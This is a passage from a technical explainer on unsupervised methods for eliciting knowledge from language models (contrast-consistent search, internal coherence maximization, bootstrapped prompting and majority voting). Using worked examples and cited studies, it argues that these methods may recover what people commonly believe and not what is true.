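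The probe in the proof also has to give opposite scores to the two halves of each pair. A probe that only detected whether a question mentions hair would give both halves a score of 1, for a consistency loss of 1. To reach zero, it would have to combine the topic with the answer, giving high scores to "Yes" texts about hair and "No" texts about everything else. A model might not represent such an odd combination. A probe that tracks common belief doesn't need one, because most people accept one half of the pair about shaving and reject the other. Common belief is therefore one of the more likely rules for a probe to find among those the theorems allow.

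### Why prominence matters

Suppose that the activations contain one direction for truth and another for what people commonly say, and that the second separates the halves of the pair about shaving more strongly. With invented scores, the losses are as follows:

| Probe | Score for "Yes" | Score for "No" | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonly said | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
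| Truth | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |

The truth probe gives the right answer, but its loss is nine times that of the "commonly said" probe. Most questions do not involve a misconception, and on those the two probes would give the same answers, with the "commonly said" probe still more confident. Training would therefore favour the "commonly said" feature because it is more salient.

This comparison assumes that both probes have weights of the same size. If the constant b is zero, multiplying the truth probe's weights by about 1.7 would bring its scores to 0.95 and 0.05 too. But training usually starts with small weights and runs for a limited number of steps, and the weights grow faster along directions that separate the pairs more. Larger weights would also increase the loss from any inconsistencies along the truth direction. The probe is therefore more likely to learn a more salient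 feature, but not certain to.

The confidence term might put truth at a further disadvantage when the model is unsure. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that scores of 0.6 and 0.4 have a higher loss (0.16) than scores of 0.99 and 0.01 (0.0001), even if 0.6 is the model's actual degree of belief. CCS scores are therefore not reliable estimates of how sure a model is. If a model has only weak evidence about the truth but clear evidence about what people say, the loss favours a probe that tracks what people say.

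In practice, a probe does not have to choose between the two features. Truth and common belief go together on most questions, so a probe can use a mixture of both. Suppose that the two halves of each pair differ by 2 units along the truth direction and 3 units along a separate common-belief direction, and that 5 of 1,000 questions involve misconceptions. The PCA probe then puts a weight of about 0.55 on truth and 0.83 on common belief. On an ordinary question whose answer is "Yes", the two contributions add up to

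0.55 × 2 + 0.83 × 3 ≈ 3.6.

On a misconception question whose true answer is "Yes", they pull in opposite directions:

0.55 × 2 − 0.83 × 3 ≈ −1.4.

The probe therefore gives the common answer on all five misconceptions, although truth is a substantial part of what it measures. If the separations were swapped, it would get all five right.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found a competing feature that nobody had planted. They tested Llama 2 7B on COPA, a dataset that asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event, such as whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 AM. CCS was usually close to chance on these questions. The strongest direction on which the two halves of each pair took opposite values tracked sentiment, with bad events at one end and good events at the other. The second strongest direction predicted the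 correct answer 70% of the time, so the model did represent the information they wanted, but less prominently than sentiment. Sentiment is not common belief, though, and this example does not show how often common belief would be more prominent than truth.

### Consistency does not single out truth

Levinstein and Herrmann make a more general argument against relying on logical consistency. For any statement x and any property P, the laws of probability guarantee that

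Pr(x and P(x)) + Pr(not x, or not P(x)) = 1.

If P means "commonly believed", the first probability is that x is both true and commonly believed. It obeys the same rule as the probability that x is true. Levinstein and Herrmann also say that a probe could pick up the property "believed by most people". They argue that checking every axiom of probability would rule out some alternatives but would not come close to isolating truth.

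The formula compares a claim with its exact logical opposite, whereas CCS compares a "Yes" text with a "No" text. For the question about shaving, "Yes" is commonly believed but false, and "No" is true but not commonly believed. Neither text is both true and commonly believed, so a probe for that combined property should give both low scores, and the consistency term would penalize the probe.

The penalty would be small if misconceptions were rare. Suppose the combined probe scores 0.95 and 0.05 on the two halves of 995 ordinary questions, and 0.05 on both halves of five misconceptions. Its average loss is about 0.0066, well below the 0.0225 of a truth probe that scores 0.85 and 0.15 throughout. A probe for "believed by most people" avoids this penalty entirely, as long as most people accept one answer and reject the other. The argument therefore applies to CCS most clearly when the rival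 property is common belief itself.

Levinstein and Herrmann also found probes with a very low loss that had learned nothing useful. They used LLaMA 30B and pairs of simple sentences, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy stayed between 50% and 57% whatever settings they tried. In the fourth-last layer, one probe had a loss of 0.003 and an accuracy of 56.8%. Its average score was 0.990 for sentences without a negation and 0.012 for sentences with one, so it had mostly learned to detect negation. A probe in an earlier layer reached a low loss in some other way, with an accuracy of 50.2%.

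This happened even though the researchers had normalized the activations to hide the grammatical difference. The probes with these detailed results were nonlinear, with an extra layer of computation, so they could pick up differences that remain after normalization removes the averages. Levinstein and Herrmann acknowledge that a better normalization might help. But a low loss does not show that a probe has found the truth.

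One possible reply is that only a few features will satisfy the consistency condition, so researchers could find them all and work out which one represents the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this idea to Burns but disagree with it, because they expect models to represent the beliefs of many different groups, each of which could be consistent. They also cite Fabien Roger, who constructed several different probes that all had low CCS loss and high accuracy. Nobody has counted how many such features a large model contains, so the disagreement remains open.

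### What the consistency term contributes

CCS uses the idea that a statement and its negation should have opposite truth values, and the PCA probe does not. If CCS found truth because of this idea, the two methods should often give different answers. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA agreed in every case more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. Two independent methods that were each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of questions, because they would both be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, PCA also gave more stable results than CCS, whose accuracy varied more with the random starting weights.

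Agreement is only indirect evidence about the consistency term. Two methods could also agree because the model itself is mistaken about the same questions, or because truth is so prominent in the data that any reasonable method would find it. A more direct test is to remove each term from the loss, as Schouten and Bloem did on five datasets where CCS works well:

| Dataset | Full CCS | Confidence term only | Consistency term only |
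|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Spanish–English translation | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| Cities | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| IMDb film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

The confidence term alone did nearly as well as the full loss, while the consistency term alone did much worse. Burns and colleagues had included the confidence term to rule out the useless solution in which every score is 0.5. Schouten and Bloem therefore tried to rule it out in other ways, such as by fixing the length of the probe's weights. Accuracy with only the consistency term still ranged from 58% to 77%, so the confidence term must do more than rule out that solution.

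Their explanation is that the confidence term steers the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. If the weights have a fixed length, only such a direction can bring the scores closer to 0 or 1. On the IMDb reviews, probes trained with only the confidence term had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the direction of greatest variation. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to 0. Consistency alone has the opposite weakness, because a direction along which the activations hardly vary can satisfy it. Every score is then close to 0.5, so the two scores in each pair add up to about 1.

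However, the consistency term is not useless. The PCA probe looks for the direction with the greatest total of (w · φ̃(x⁺) − w · φ̃(x⁻))² over all pairs. If a and b stand for the two values being subtracted, this total is

Σa² + Σb² − 2Σab.

Only the last part measures whether the two halves take opposite values. The other parts grow with any kind of variation, so the PCA probe can end up with a direction that has little to do with the answer. This seems to have happened when Schouten and Bloem read the activations at the full stop after the answer instead of at the answer itself:

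| Dataset | PCA probe | CCS (median) | Opposite values only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 56% | 92% | 93% |
| Cities | 51% | 98% | 99% |
| Amazon reviews | 53% | 93% | 93% |

The last column shows a method that Schouten and Bloem developed to replace CCS's training with a direct calculation. It keeps only the part of the total that involves ab, and picks the direction in which the two halves most strongly take opposite values. Its success shows that comparing the halves can remove distractions that mislead PCA. Fry, Fallows and colleagues also found, in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, that the exact form of the CCS loss is not essential. With one setting, their loss based on the midpoint of each pair and the displacement between its halves led to nearly the same weights as CCS.

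Consistency helps exclude features that are the same in both halves of a pair, such as the length or topic of a question. It does much less to separate truth from other features that reverse when the answer changes, such as common belief. Which of these the probe picks out depends largely on how prominent each one is.

### Choosing which end means "true"

Even a probe that perfectly separates true answers from false ones does not indicate which group is true. Swapping the scores 1 and 0 leaves the loss unchanged, so training can produce a probe that gives high scores to either true texts or false ones. The PCA probe has the same problem, because the direction w and its reverse explain the same amount of variation.

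Burns and colleagues settled this by computing the accuracy on each test set both ways and reporting the higher figure. Farquhar and colleagues did the same, calling it truth-disambiguation. The reported accuracy therefore cannot fall below 50%, and the evaluation uses correct answers even though the training does not. This helps only slightly on a large set of ordinary questions, because a handful of known answers would usually be enough to make the choice. On a small set, or one made up of misconceptions, it can noticeably inflate the score.

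Conjunctions, statements that join two claims with "and", can show which end of a probe means "true" without any known answers. Burns and colleagues describe this method in principle, and Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang used it in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* to make CCS fully unsupervised. If a probe separates true claims from false ones, joining a claim from each group always produces a false statement, because one part of it is false. The end where the probe places these joined statements should therefore be the "false" end.

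This procedure works equally well for a probe that has learned common belief. Most people who reject the claim "cats are reptiles" would also reject "shaving thickens hair and cats are reptiles". The probe would therefore place the joined statements at the end for claims that people reject, and the procedure would label the other end "true", even though that end includes the myth that shaving thickens hair.

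## What a search for coherent labels rewards

A CCS probe can reach the lowest possible loss with any yes-or-no rule, however arbitrary. Internal coherence maximization (ICM), which Wen and colleagues proposed in 2025, has a stricter objective. It ignores activations and instead labels each claim in a dataset "True" or "False", searching for the set of labels that a pretrained model can most easily predict from one another. Developers can then put the labelled claims in a prompt as examples, or train the model further on them (fine-tuning).

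### The score

ICM relies on *in-context learning*, the ability of language models to learn a task from examples in the prompt. Suppose a prompt lists 100 sums, each labeled "True" or "False", and ends with an unlabeled sum. If the labels are accurate, a capable model will give a high probability to the correct label for the last sum. If the labels are random, the model will give each label a probability nearer to 50%, because there is no pattern to continue.

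*Mutual predictability* repeats this test for every label. For a set D of claims xᵢ with labels yᵢ, it is

P(D) = Σᵢ log Pr(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims in D).

The logarithm of a probability is never above 0. P is therefore 0 if the model gives every label a probability of 1, and it becomes more negative as the labels get harder to predict.

This measure has a useless solution. If every label in the prompt is "True", the model will probably predict "True" again, so a search could do well by giving every claim the same label. Wen and colleagues therefore subtract I(D), a count of contradictions. The rules for these are very simple. Two different answers to a mathematics problem cannot both be true, for example, and response A cannot be better than response B if B is also better than A. The full score is

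U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D),

where α sets how much mutual predictability counts relative to contradictions. The researchers started with α = 50 and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 when the search was rejecting too many labels.

At α = 50, a contradiction barely affects the score. Each contradictory pair lowers the score by 2 points because the formula counts it twice. The score would fall by about as much if the probability of a single label dropped from 90% to 86.5%. This may be why maximizing the score still left many contradictions, and why the search also repairs them directly.

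### The search

A set of 1,000 claims has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings, far too many to score. ICM builds up a labelling gradually instead, using a procedure inspired by simulated annealing, a search method that accepts some changes for the worse early on to avoid getting stuck:

1. Choose a few claims, usually eight, label them at random and repair any contradictions.
2. Choose another claim, which may or may not have a label already. Claims with a logical connection to labelled ones are more likely to come up.
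3. Give it whichever label the model considers more probable in light of all the others.
4. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try every consistent combination of labels for the two claims and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Compare the new total score with the old one. If it has risen, keep the change. If it has fallen by an amount d, keep the change with a probability of e^(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on.
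6. Return to step 2.

The first version of the paper by Wen and colleagues illustrates the repair step with sums. The set already contains "5 + 5 = 8", labelled true, and the search picks "5 + 5 = 10". Labelling both true would be contradictory, so the search compares the alternatives and can relabel the old claim false. A wrong label from the random start doesn't have to block a correct one later.

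The temperature starts at 10 and equals 10 / (1 + 0.99 ln n) at step n. If the model gives a new label a probability of 90%, adding that label lowers the score by about 5.3 points, unless it makes other labels easier to predict. After a drop of that size, the search would keep the label with a probability of 59% at the first step but only 3% at the 300th. Late in the search, a new label usually has to make the existing ones more predictable to be kept.

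### A case in which common belief scores higher

The following four claims, with invented probabilities, show how a popular misconception could win. There are two labellings to compare:

| Claim | Labels for what is true | Labels for what people commonly say |
|---|---|---|
| Shaving makes hair grow back thicker | False | True |
| Shaving does not make hair grow back thicker | True | False |
| Cats are mammals | True | True |
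| Cats are reptiles | False | False |

Neither labelling contains a contradiction, so I is 0 for both. Suppose that the model predicts each label with a probability of 0.8 under "true" and 0.9 under "commonly said". The scores are

U(true) = 50 × 4 × log 0.8 ≈ −44.6

U(commonly said) = 50 × 4 × log 0.9 ≈ −21.1.

The common answers score higher, so a search that maximized the score would choose them. It would choose the true answers if the two probabilities were swapped. The objective can therefore favor either set of answers, and the example doesn't show which labelling is more predictable for real models.

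In a larger dataset, the objective also favors giving all the misconceptions the same kind of label. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 questions involve misconceptions. The labels on the other 995 fit "true" and "commonly said" equally well, so they provide no evidence about which one the labels follow. Suppose also that the model initially assigns equal probability to the two, and a 10% error rate to the labels under either. If all five misconceptions have the common label, or all five have the correct one, the model can predict each label from the other four with a probability of about 0.9, and together the five contribute −26 to the score. If three have the common label and two the correct one, they contribute −325.

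In this simplified case, ICM would tend to label all of the misconceptions correctly or all of them incorrectly. The outcome could depend on chance, because the labels given to the first few misconceptions would influence the rest. It could also depend on the wording of the prompt.

### Results on standard tasks

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, where the task was to judge whether a proposed solution was correct. They also used Alpaca, a collection of user requests with two responses each, where the task was to pick the more helpful and harmless one. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for Alpaca, on labels from different sources:

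| Source of labels | GSM8K | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| ICM | 77.0% | 68.0% |
| Correct answers | 78.1% | – |
| Human annotators | – | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 75.1% | 65.2% |
| CCS probe, for comparison | 67.0% | 53.0% |

ICM nearly matched the correct answers on GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and did better than the human labels on Alpaca. The results surprised the researchers, so they checked for leaks by removing the correct labels from the data files and rerunning the method. One of them also replicated the findings with separate code.

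Neither GSM8K nor Alpaca can show whether ICM follows truth or common belief. Few people hold mistaken beliefs about the sums in GSM8K, so the correct label is also the one that most people would accept after checking. On Alpaca, the "correct" answer is the majority vote of four people, which is a common opinion. The human training labels came from one person per example. A method that recovered the typical rater's opinion could beat those labels simply because one person's judgements are noisier than a vote.

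They also used a larger-scale variant to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The ordinary version requires all the labelled examples to fit in one prompt. The variant splits the data into parts, fine-tunes a model on all but one part, uses it to relabel the part left out, and repeats this for each part. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to score the assistant's responses during training. The resulting assistant matched one trained with high-quality human labels on average, scoring better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. These scores came from a different reward model, so they measure how highly that model rated the responses, which is only loosely related to whether the responses were true.

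### Which parts of ICM do the work

Language models tolerate some wrong labels, which could explain why ICM's labels did as well as correct ones. To check, Wen and colleagues made labels with the same accuracy as ICM's but with the errors placed at random. Models prompted with ICM's labels always did substantially better.

Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, found the same thing when they used ICM to infer how people from a particular country or political group would answer survey questions. ICM's labels led to answers about 8 percentage points more accurate than those from equally accurate labels with scattered errors. So it seems to matter whether the errors fit in with the other labels. Popular misconceptions might be errors that fit in, since the same people tend to hold many of them.

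Without the contradiction rules, ICM did only moderately worse on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca the search almost always ended up giving every claim the same label. Wen and colleagues concluded that ICM succeeded mainly because of mutual predictability, and that the rules served mostly to prevent this kind of collapse. ICM starts from random labels, and on TruthfulQA a smaller Llama model did only moderately worse when all of the starting labels were wrong.

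Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, doubted that mutual predictability was so important. They tried to match ICM's results with simpler methods that never compute it. The most useful one was *bootstrapped few-shot prompting*, which works as follows:

1. Ask the model to label some claims without giving it any examples.
2. Pick eight of its predictions, half of them "True" and half "False", and use them as examples in a prompt to label another batch of claims.
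3. Pick a larger number of the new predictions and use them as examples in the final prompt.

The researchers measured each method by how much of the possible improvement it achieved. This is

(accuracy of the method − accuracy without examples) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy without examples).

On GSM8K, Alpaca and TruthfulQA, the results were:

| Method | Share recovered by prompting | Share recovered by fine-tuning |
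|---|---|---|
| Examples with random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with contradictions removed | 83–100% | 91–99% |

Even examples with random labels recovered more than half of the improvement, since they still show the model the format of the task and the kind of claim it has to judge. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label was within one percentage point of prompting with correct labels. But on GSM8K, accuracy with random labels levelled off at about 61%, compared with about 68% for correct ones. Much of what looks like finding the truth on these benchmarks may therefore be the model working out what the task is.

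Bootstrapping may still reward mutual predictability indirectly, because each round uses earlier labels to predict new ones, but it doesn't search for the best-scoring set of labels. In the comments on Wen and colleagues' post announcing ICM, a researcher who mentored follow-up work wrote that the results had made them "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing". Another reader, who was replicating the method, thought that consistency and the wording of the task mattered much more.

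Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM, as did other researchers they spoke to. They used the official code with settings the original researchers confirmed. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before the search had finished 256 examples. On the task of guessing a blogger's gender, it peaked at about 65% and fell to about 60%. Someone without correct answers would not know when to stop the search.

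The prompts in the original comparisons also ended with a stray space, which made the Llama models predict a number instead of a word. Removing the space slightly improved accuracy on prompts without examples, so the original comparisons may have somewhat exaggerated ICM's advantage over plain prompting.

ICM is also slow. Every step requires the model to predict all the existing labels again, so the total computation grows with the square of the number of examples. Labelling 256 examples took hours on four high-end processors, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes. Canavan and colleagues chose bootstrapping over ICM for their own experiments because it was faster, citing the finding that its labels were about as accurate as ICM's.

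Mahbub and colleagues had more success with ICM. They ran the search from several random starts, kept the labelling with the best score, and tested six models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families. In more than half the cases, ICM's labels produced most of the improvement that correct labels did. The smallest OLMo model was an exception: on three of four datasets, it did worse with ICM's examples than with no examples. Mahbub and colleagues warn that the search has several settings that may need adjusting for each dataset, which is difficult without correct answers to check against.

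Shrivastava and colleagues are careful about what their own results mean. They describe the conditions as idealized in these respects:

- The training data contained roughly equal numbers of true and false claims.
- No widespread feature was more salient than the correct answer.
- Every question had an objective answer.

They see no strong reason to expect such simple techniques to extract superhuman knowledge from very powerful models, since the techniques may fail where "some consistent and salient human beliefs are wrong". When they increased the training set from about 2,000 to 30,000 examples, fine-tuning on correct labels became about 10 percentage points more accurate, while the unsupervised methods improved less, stayed the same or fell to near chance. In later tests, bootstrapping and other unsupervised methods did significantly worse on less convenient data, including data with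 planted distractors.

### Why the target has to be salient

The labels that ICM finds depend on where the search starts and how the prompt describes the task, as well as on the score. For example, ICM failed to find a preference for poems about the sun, although the labels that Wen and colleagues intended would probably have scored well. A model that saw enough correctly labelled pairs could easily learn that the better poem always contained the word "sun", and then predict the remaining labels. But the search begins with a few random labels and the model's existing judgement of what makes a good poem, and neither favours poems about the sun.

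This limitation and the problem of popular misconceptions have the same cause. ICM can find any concept that is salient to the model under the given description, and it can find truth only if truth is salient. For factual questions, the prompt ended with "I think this Claim is", followed by "True" or "False". People complete a sentence like that with what they believe. A model that learned from their writing could reasonably take the task to be predicting people's beliefs, and the labels on ordinary questions would not correct it.

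There is good evidence that ICM can recover what people say when the prompt asks for it. Mahbub and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 70B to answer international survey questions as people in one of 13 countries would. With examples labelled by ICM, the model predicted the most common answer 71.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% for examples with the real survey answers. So the objective that Wen and colleagues used to find correct solutions to maths problems can also find majority opinions. But the prompts named the country and the questions were mostly about opinions, so the experiment does not show that ICM tends towards common belief when the prompt asks for the truth.

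In the same experiment, the most coherent labels were not always the most accurate. ICM did worst for Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain. For each country, the researchers supplied the real answers to four of the questions on which the model's predictions were least certain, then ran the search again with those answers fixed. The coherence score fell for all three countries, but accuracy rose, by more than 30 percentage points for Nigeria. According to the researchers, the real answers corrected systematic errors in how the model represented people's views in these countries.

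ICM's labels come from patterns in the pretraining text, and Mahbub and colleagues warn that this text may misrepresent majority opinion in places with little internet presence. In such cases, ICM's labels may be closer to what is popular in the text than to what most people in those places believe.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei) applies ICM to three datasets of moral judgements, partly because correct labels for them are hard to establish. When the correct answer is in dispute, it is even harder to tell whether a coherent set of labels reflects anything more than widely shared opinion.

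### Whether mutual predictability answers the objection to CCS

Farquhar and colleagues objected that CCS often fails to find knowledge because many other prominent features are also logically consistent. Wen and colleagues claim that mutual predictability addresses this problem, and they are partly right. A language model would struggle to infer a rule such as "the question has an even number of letters" from examples, so labels that followed it would have a poor ICM score. The theorem about arbitrary rules therefore does not apply to ICM.

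But Farquhar and colleagues were also worried about less arbitrary alternatives to truth, such as the opinion of a character or the beliefs of a social group. A model can infer these from examples, as the survey experiment shows. Mutual predictability excludes only the rules that a model can't recognize, and common belief is probably one of the easiest to recognize. ICM was much more accurate than CCS on the benchmarks, but this doesn't show that it follows truth rather than common belief, because on GSM8K and Alpaca a method that followed common belief could have done just as well.

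The two methods look even more similar when compared on activations. Shrivastava and colleagues tested a probe trained with a version of mutual predictability, and it performed about as well as CCS. Their explanation is that, for a probe, both objectives favour directions that separate the two groups by a wide margin. The confidence term has this effect in CCS. For probes, then, mutual predictability may be another way of choosing the most prominent distinction. The result need not apply to the original ICM, which uses prompts and can draw on everything the model has learned about a task.

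Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give a theoretical account of when such methods should work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the pretrained model gives to the whole set:

χ = log₂ Pr(a₁) + log₂ Pr(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ Pr(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

If coherence is measured by how well the model predicts each answer from the earlier ones, the most coherent set of answers is the one the model could compress into the fewest bits. ICM uses a closely related measure, in which the model predicts each answer from all the others.

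Coherence depends on how often answers occur together, not only on how popular each one is. Suppose that 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Another 35% put mustard on their burgers, but only half of them use ketchup on their fries. Mustard is more popular for burgers, but "mayonnaise and mayonnaise" has a probability of 0.3 and "mustard and ketchup" only 0.175, so the mayonnaise answers are more coherent. Similarly, correct answers could be less popular individually but more coherent as a set, if people who reject the myth about shaving also tend to reject other myths. But people who believe one myth could equally turn out to believe most of the others, in which case the common answers would be more coherent.

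Qiu and colleagues also prove a lower limit on accuracy for a method that balances coherence against agreement with N known answers. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the accuracy is at least

1 − √[(2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N], where G = −2χ* + log₂ e

and χ* is the coherence of the correct answers. The guarantee gets weaker as the correct answers become less probable according to the model. A correct answer with a probability of 90% adds about 0.15 bits to −χ*, while one with a probability of 10% adds 3.3 bits, about 22 times as much. Popular misconceptions are the questions on which correct answers are most likely to have such low probabilities, unless the other answers in the set lead the model to expect accurate text.

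The formula also requires some known answers. When N is small, the limit falls below zero and guarantees nothing. Qiu and colleagues regard the process as partly supervised, because the pretrained model already contains information from human-written text. They offer a conjecture, but no proof, about when a search with no known answers would reach the same result.

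## What voting and agreement between models reward

ICM looks for agreement among answers to different questions, while in majority voting a developer collects many answers to the same question and keeps the most common one. The votes can come from several models or from a single model, whose answers vary because it picks each word at random according to its probabilities. Neither version needs to be given any correct answers. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) sets out a protocol in which the majority vote of eleven language models stands in for the truth when researchers classify texts.

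### The arithmetic of a majority

Suppose that a question has two possible answers and that each of 25 independent votes is right with probability p. The majority is right if at least 13 of the votes are, which has a probability of

Σ C(25, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)²⁵⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 13 to 25,

where C(25, k) is the number of ways to choose k votes out of 25. The results for a few values of p are:

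| Chance that each vote is right | Majority of 25 is right | Majority of 125 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 15% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 85% | 99% |

Voting strengthens whichever answer is already more common. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate errors caused by taking too few samples from errors that occur because the model's most probable answer is wrong. Extra samples quickly remove the first kind of error, but if the most probable answer is wrong, they make it more certain to win. Without outside information, developers generally can't tell which kind of error they face, because a decisive majority looks reliable even when it is wrong.

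Benchmark accuracy can hide this. Suppose again that 5 of 1,000 questions involve popular misconceptions, and that a model gives the common answer to every question 90% of the time. A single answer is right 89.6% of the time overall and 10% of the time on the misconceptions. Voting over 25 samples raises overall accuracy to 99.5% and lowers accuracy on the misconceptions to almost zero.

The benefit of voting also depends on how a model's errors are spread across questions. A model that is right 60% of the time might have a 60% chance on every question, in which case 25 votes raise its accuracy to 85%. But if it always gets the same 60% of questions right and the other 40% wrong, voting changes nothing.

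### When wrong answers scatter

Voting has an easier job when there are many possible wrong answers, as in most mathematics problems. The correct answer then needs only more votes than any single wrong answer, which can be far less than half. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) proves that if the correct answer has a probability of p₁ and each wrong answer k a smaller probability pₖ, the most common of N answers is correct with a probability of at least

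1 − Σₖ e^(−N(√p₁ − √pₖ)²).

Suppose a model gets a problem right 40% of the time and divides its errors evenly among 12 wrong answers, so that each wrong answer has a probability of 5%. By this formula, a vote over 25 samples is right at least 81% of the time, and one over 50 samples at least 99.7%. If all the errors were the same wrong answer, a vote over 25 samples would be right only 15% of the time.

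Good results on mathematics are weak evidence that voting will correct popular misconceptions, because misconceptions do not scatter across different wrong answers the way slips in a long calculation can.

### Why different models make the same mistakes

Polling several models can correct a mistake that only one of them makes. But the models' errors are not independent, because developers train them on overlapping text that repeats many of the same popular claims.

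Shared errors can be hard to notice when the models are mostly right. Suppose five models each answer 99.5% of questions correctly. If their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong on about one question in 800,000. If all five shared the same misconceptions, they would vote unanimously for the wrong answer on five questions in 1,000. Both groups would agree nearly all the time, so a high rate of agreement does not show that the models' errors are independent.

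Correlation also limits how much extra votes can add. If every pair among n votes has a correlation of ρ, their average is about as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. With a correlation of 0.3, 25 votes are worth about three, and no number of votes is worth more than 3.3. A majority of three independent votes that are each right 60% of the time is right about 65% of the time, compared with 85% for 25.

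Real models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, models agreed substantially more often than the one-third expected from random choices. Two closely related Llama models chose the same wrong option on 97% of the questions they both missed. More accurate models had more correlated errors, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

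*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even clearer pattern on legal questions, where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. That comparison favors the single model a little, because identifying the best model requires some known correct answers. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but with 15 models some of those answers could be lucky guesses.

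### A direct test of voting

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether voting makes models more truthful when there is no way to check their answers. They used five open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters: Gemma-3-4B, GPT-oss-20B, GPT-oss-120B, Qwen-32B and Qwen3-235B. For each question, they drew 25 answers from each model at each of two temperatures, settings that control how random the answers are. A vote therefore took 25 times as much computation as a single answer. They also pooled the models' answers to get 125 votes per question.

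The paper's abstract mentions five benchmarks, but the voting results cover four. All the questions had two possible answers. The ranges below run from the least to the most accurate model, at the higher temperature:

| Benchmark | Questions | Single answer | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (factual questions) | 100 | 61–80% | 61–80% |
| Com2Sense (whether an everyday scenario makes sense) | 100 | 52–76% | 28–77% |
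| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 35 | 10–28% | 9–29% |
| Predict-the-Future (events after the models' training) | 100 | 49–53% | 45–54% |

Voting did not consistently improve accuracy. Neither did giving more weight to confident answers, taking the single most confident answer, or giving more weight to answers the models expected to be popular. The largest gain from plain voting was on BoolQ, where GPT-oss-20B went from 74.0% to 79.9%. With only 100 questions, the margin of error on each figure is about 8 to 10 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed modest improvements.

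Each of the other three benchmarks has a weakness as a test. On Com2Sense, voting appears to have lowered GPT-oss-20B's accuracy from 62.5% to 38.9%. If both figures are right, the correct answer received at least 39% of the votes, on average, on the questions where it lost. Votes that close should often produce a different winner when researchers sample again, but the winner changed between the two temperatures in only 1.5% of cases on this benchmark. Part of the drop may come from how the researchers extracted or scored the answers.

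Humanity's Last Exam selected questions that leading models of the time got wrong, which could explain why these models did much worse than guessing. On Predict-the-Future, every method scored close to 50%. The models may have known nothing useful about the events, in which case there was nothing for any method to extract.

The evidence of shared errors is stronger. When more than one model got a question wrong on MATH, a collection of competition problems, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also drew 200 samples for each of 128 problems and looked at the problems where the most common answer was wrong. That answer made up 65–87% of the wrong responses on MATH and 20–63% on AIME, a harder competition. These figures overstate how much mathematical errors usually cluster, because a wrong answer is more likely to be the most common one on problems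 where errors cluster.

In another experiment, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave the models 10,000 strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no correct answer, but the choices of some pairs of models still had correlations as high as 0.35. Shared knowledge therefore cannot be the only reason models agree. They may also guess in similar ways when they have no information about the answer.

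The models were good at predicting how other language models would vote, but their stated confidence was only weakly related to whether their answers were correct. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest using predicted agreement as a warning sign that a question needs outside checking.

### Choosing the answer that is more popular than expected

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a way to find the truth even when most voters are wrong. Each voter answers the question and also predicts how others will answer. The "surprisingly popular" rule picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

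Their main example is the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" Most people say yes because Philadelphia is a large and famous city in that state. The capital is in fact Harrisburg. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues illustrate the rule with invented numbers:

| Voters | Share of voters | Answer | Predicted share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 80% | Yes | 95% |
| Informed | 20% | No | 80% |

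The average prediction for "yes" is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%, but only 80% of people say "yes". "No" gets 20% of the votes, more than the predicted 8%, so the rule correctly picks "no".

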